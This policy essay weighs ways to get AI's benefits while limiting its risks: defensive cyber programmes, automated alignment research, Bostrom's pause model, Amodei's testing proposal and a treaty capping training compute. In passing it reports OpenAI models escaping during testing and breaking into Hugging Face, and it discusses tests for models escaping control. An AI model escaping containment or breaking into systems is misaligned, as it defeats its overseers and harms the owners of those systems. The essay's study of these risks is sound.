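A model that finds a security flaw can help the software's owner fix it. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, from general release and gave it to selected organizations so they could secure their software. Anthropic called this Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. More secure software means fewer break-ins for customers. It also makes the transition safer, because dangerous models are harder to steal and a model that escapes, as OpenAI's models did during a test, has fewer systems it can break into.

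Defenders have a limited head start. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's hacking ability doubles about every five months, and that Chinese and open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) are about eight months behind the best models. If so, defenders with the best models have roughly three times the ability of attackers without them, but only about eight months to use each advance before attackers have it too.

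Fist and colleagues propose a three-year national effort, Operation Patchlight, to give defenders of critical infrastructure free AI tools and computing power. Another proposal, the Great Refactor, would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. The benefits of translation should last longer than those of patching, because translation also removes flaws nobody has found.

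Better security could even bring near-term benefits sooner. Fist and colleagues think the US government might not have restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Claude Fable if important software had been secure at the start of 2026.

The danger is that a model able to find flaws can also exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but had an unclear practical advantage in finding them. This is worrying because defenders need to find flaws more than they need to exploit them. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) adds that AI's unreliability favours attackers, who lose less when it fails. For example, a hospital may lose its records if it installs a faulty patch, whereas an attacker whose tool fails can try again.

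The tools also have to reach defenders. *The dual-use gap* warns that small organizations, local governments and the maintainers of open-source software may lack them, so average security could improve while the weakest targets became more exposed. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, advises planning in advance how to get new technology to defenders. Glasswing prudently reached selected organizations first, but the people it left out may need the most help.

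### AI that does alignment research

AI agents can already propose and run alignment experiments, as nine copies of Claude did in Anthropic's April demonstration. Customers also pay for the ability to work on a long research problem, so improving this ability could serve both goals.

But the same agents speed up capability research. Suppose that dangerous AI is 24 months away at today's pace, and that agents make capability research twice as fast, so it arrives in 12. The effect on alignment depends on how much faster the agents make alignment research:

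| Speed of alignment research | Alignment work done before dangerous AI arrives |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times today's | 18 months' worth |
| 2 times | 24 months' worth |
| 3 times | 36 months' worth |

Agents improve the odds in this example only if they speed up alignment research more than capability research. The reverse could easily happen, because a program can often score an improvement in capability automatically, but people have to judge whether an alignment result is right. Companies could offset this by giving alignment teams more agents and processors. Fist and colleagues suggest that the US government could subsidise computing power for those teams.

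MIRI researchers doubt that automating alignment research can be the main plan. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that early human-level AI may not solve the hardest problems quickly, while more capable AI would be more dangerous to build. The agents would have to be aligned already, or people would need a way to get honest work out of misaligned ones. Scher and colleagues call relying on this plan "an irresponsible gamble", though they concede that it might work if companies were much more careful than they are now.

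This is a good reason not to build more dangerous models merely in the hope that they will align themselves, but a much weaker reason to avoid using existing agents for experiments that people can check. Those agents would help even if humans still had to solve the hardest problems.

### If fewer people died during the wait

Medicine could also help alignment research indirectly. In Bostrom's 2026 model, if medicine sharply reduced deaths without superintelligence, people alive today would have less to lose by giving safety researchers more time.

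Bostrom considers an extreme case in which the yearly death rate falls from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,400 as soon as superintelligence becomes possible. He assumes the same rate after a successful launch, so people would no longer need superintelligence to live longer. They would still want it because he also assumes it would make life twice as good.

The table gives the best pause if the system is ready now and safety progress later slows to 5% and then 2% a year. The first column uses a 3% discount rate. Bostrom doesn't show the same case at 1.5%, but the author's calculation from Bostrom's equations gives identical pauses, so a lower discount rate alone doesn't explain the longer pauses in the last column.

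| Starting launch risk | Death rate stays at 1 in 40 | Falls to 1 in 1,400, 3% discount rate | Falls to 1 in 1,400, 1.5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

At a discount rate of 3%, the effect is modest unless the starting risk is high, because discounting makes people impatient even if nobody dies. The sum of the death rate and the discount rate falls from 5.5% to 3.1% a year, a drop of less than half. At a discount rate of 1.5%, the sum falls from 4% to 1.6%.

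Waiting longer doesn't always make the launch much safer. With a starting risk of 50%, the launch risk is 20% after 6.3 years and still 17% after 14.9, because safety research is advancing slowly by then. Better medicine gives researchers more time, but that improves the odds only if they can still make progress.

People could start waiting longer even before death rates fell. Bostrom imagines them becoming confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting a little under ten years does now.

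Bostrom doesn't expect such a fall in death rates soon, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. He thinks a sudden change around that time would more likely be for the worse, for example because AI had spread biological weapons or helped cause a war. If the death rate doubled, the best pause at a starting risk of 80% would shrink from 6.3 years to 2.6. In this model, biodefence is valuable partly because it keeps people from becoming desperate enough to launch early.

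### Strict tests for AI, quick approval for medicines

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes both binding tests for the most capable models and faster approval for medicines, and explains how each would work.

Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for its ability to hack, help make biological weapons, escape control, and automate research that makes those dangers worse. The government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. He compares this to how regulators treat aircraft, and says much stricter rules may be necessary later.

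Amodei wants drug regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions in place of slow experiments. AI might predict whether a drug is toxic, choose the dose, or model the comparison group so that a trial needs fewer patients. Regulators would still have to reject predictions that proved unreliable, and Amodei acknowledges the danger of approving "snake-oil drugs".

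Combining stricter AI testing with faster drug approval could leave patients better off even if the tests delayed AI. If testing held back a model by six months, and a drug it helped to find took five years to approve instead of seven and a half, patients would still get the drug two years sooner. But Amodei offers expectations about AI-designed drugs rather than trial results, and politicians could easily pass faster drug approval, the more popular policy, without the tests.

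Testing before release also comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. Companies also use their newest models internally to automate research, which is one of the dangers Amodei wants testers to examine. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report on risks from internal use, according to Fist and colleagues. Reporting is a start, but a rule that mainly controls releases would still let companies decide what they run internally.

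### A treaty that keeps current AI

Scher and colleagues would go much further and stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using the AI they have. The United States and China would lead the agreement. Its limits depend on how many arithmetic operations developers use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
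| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |

Inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Companies could keep running existing models and developing AI for specific purposes, such as self-driving cars. They could presumably also keep developing medical AI built for one task, and many of the cures might come from it.

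The treaty would also ban some AI research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After a little over four years at that rate, developers could do with 10<sup>22</sup> operations what takes 10<sup>24</sup> today, and the treaty's limits would no longer be effective.

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up beneficial AI and the United States' lead, and creates some openings for authoritarian governments. It might also slow alignment research. If Amodei is right that researchers learn more from stronger models, a halt would leave them studying less and less informative systems for many years. Scher and colleagues would answer that building stronger models might kill everyone.

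The promise to preserve current uses also depends on stopping AI development in time. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, because once one exists, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how companies train it. Mythos may already have made it harder to leave current uses alone. A freeze in December 2026 would preserve useful medical and coding assistants, but also models that can break into computers, so an earlier treaty could have preserved existing uses more safely.

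Governments show little sign of agreeing to any of this soon, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. But their proposal would stop the development of more capable AI without switching off the AI people already use.

### Do today's profits pay for tomorrow's danger?

The main objection to separating AI's benefits from its risks is that revenue from beneficial uses funds the development that creates the risks. A hospital that buys an AI service gives the company money for its next model, even if the hospital uses the service only to find cures. Popular products can also win the company political allies who oppose limits on it.

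One answer is to limit what companies can do with the money. Under the treaty, companies couldn't train a model above the limit regardless of their revenue, so investors would have less reason to finance one. Moving researchers and computing power out of automated research, as Fist and colleagues propose, or reserving a minimum share of computing power for customers would have a similar effect. Companies could still earn money but would spend less of it on capability research.

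These answers depend on checking what companies do with their chips. Fist and colleagues say that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology for doing so. They warn that without progress, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because governments that can't tell safe computing from dangerous computing may have to stop both.

Governments and donors can also pay for protection without giving much money to the leading AI companies. Respirators, wastewater monitoring and small medical models don't require the next general-purpose AI system. Operation Patchlight, by contrast, would rely on the best models and could strengthen the companies that make them.

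Even then, the protection may be worth the faster AI development that the extra revenue pays for. Suppose protective uses bring in 5% of a company's income and its next model is a year away. If losing that income slowed the work in proportion, refusing to sell those services would delay the model by less than three weeks and leave hospitals and software unprotected. The objection is much stronger against AI sales as a whole, because most provide no special protection and together they pay for a large part of the next model.
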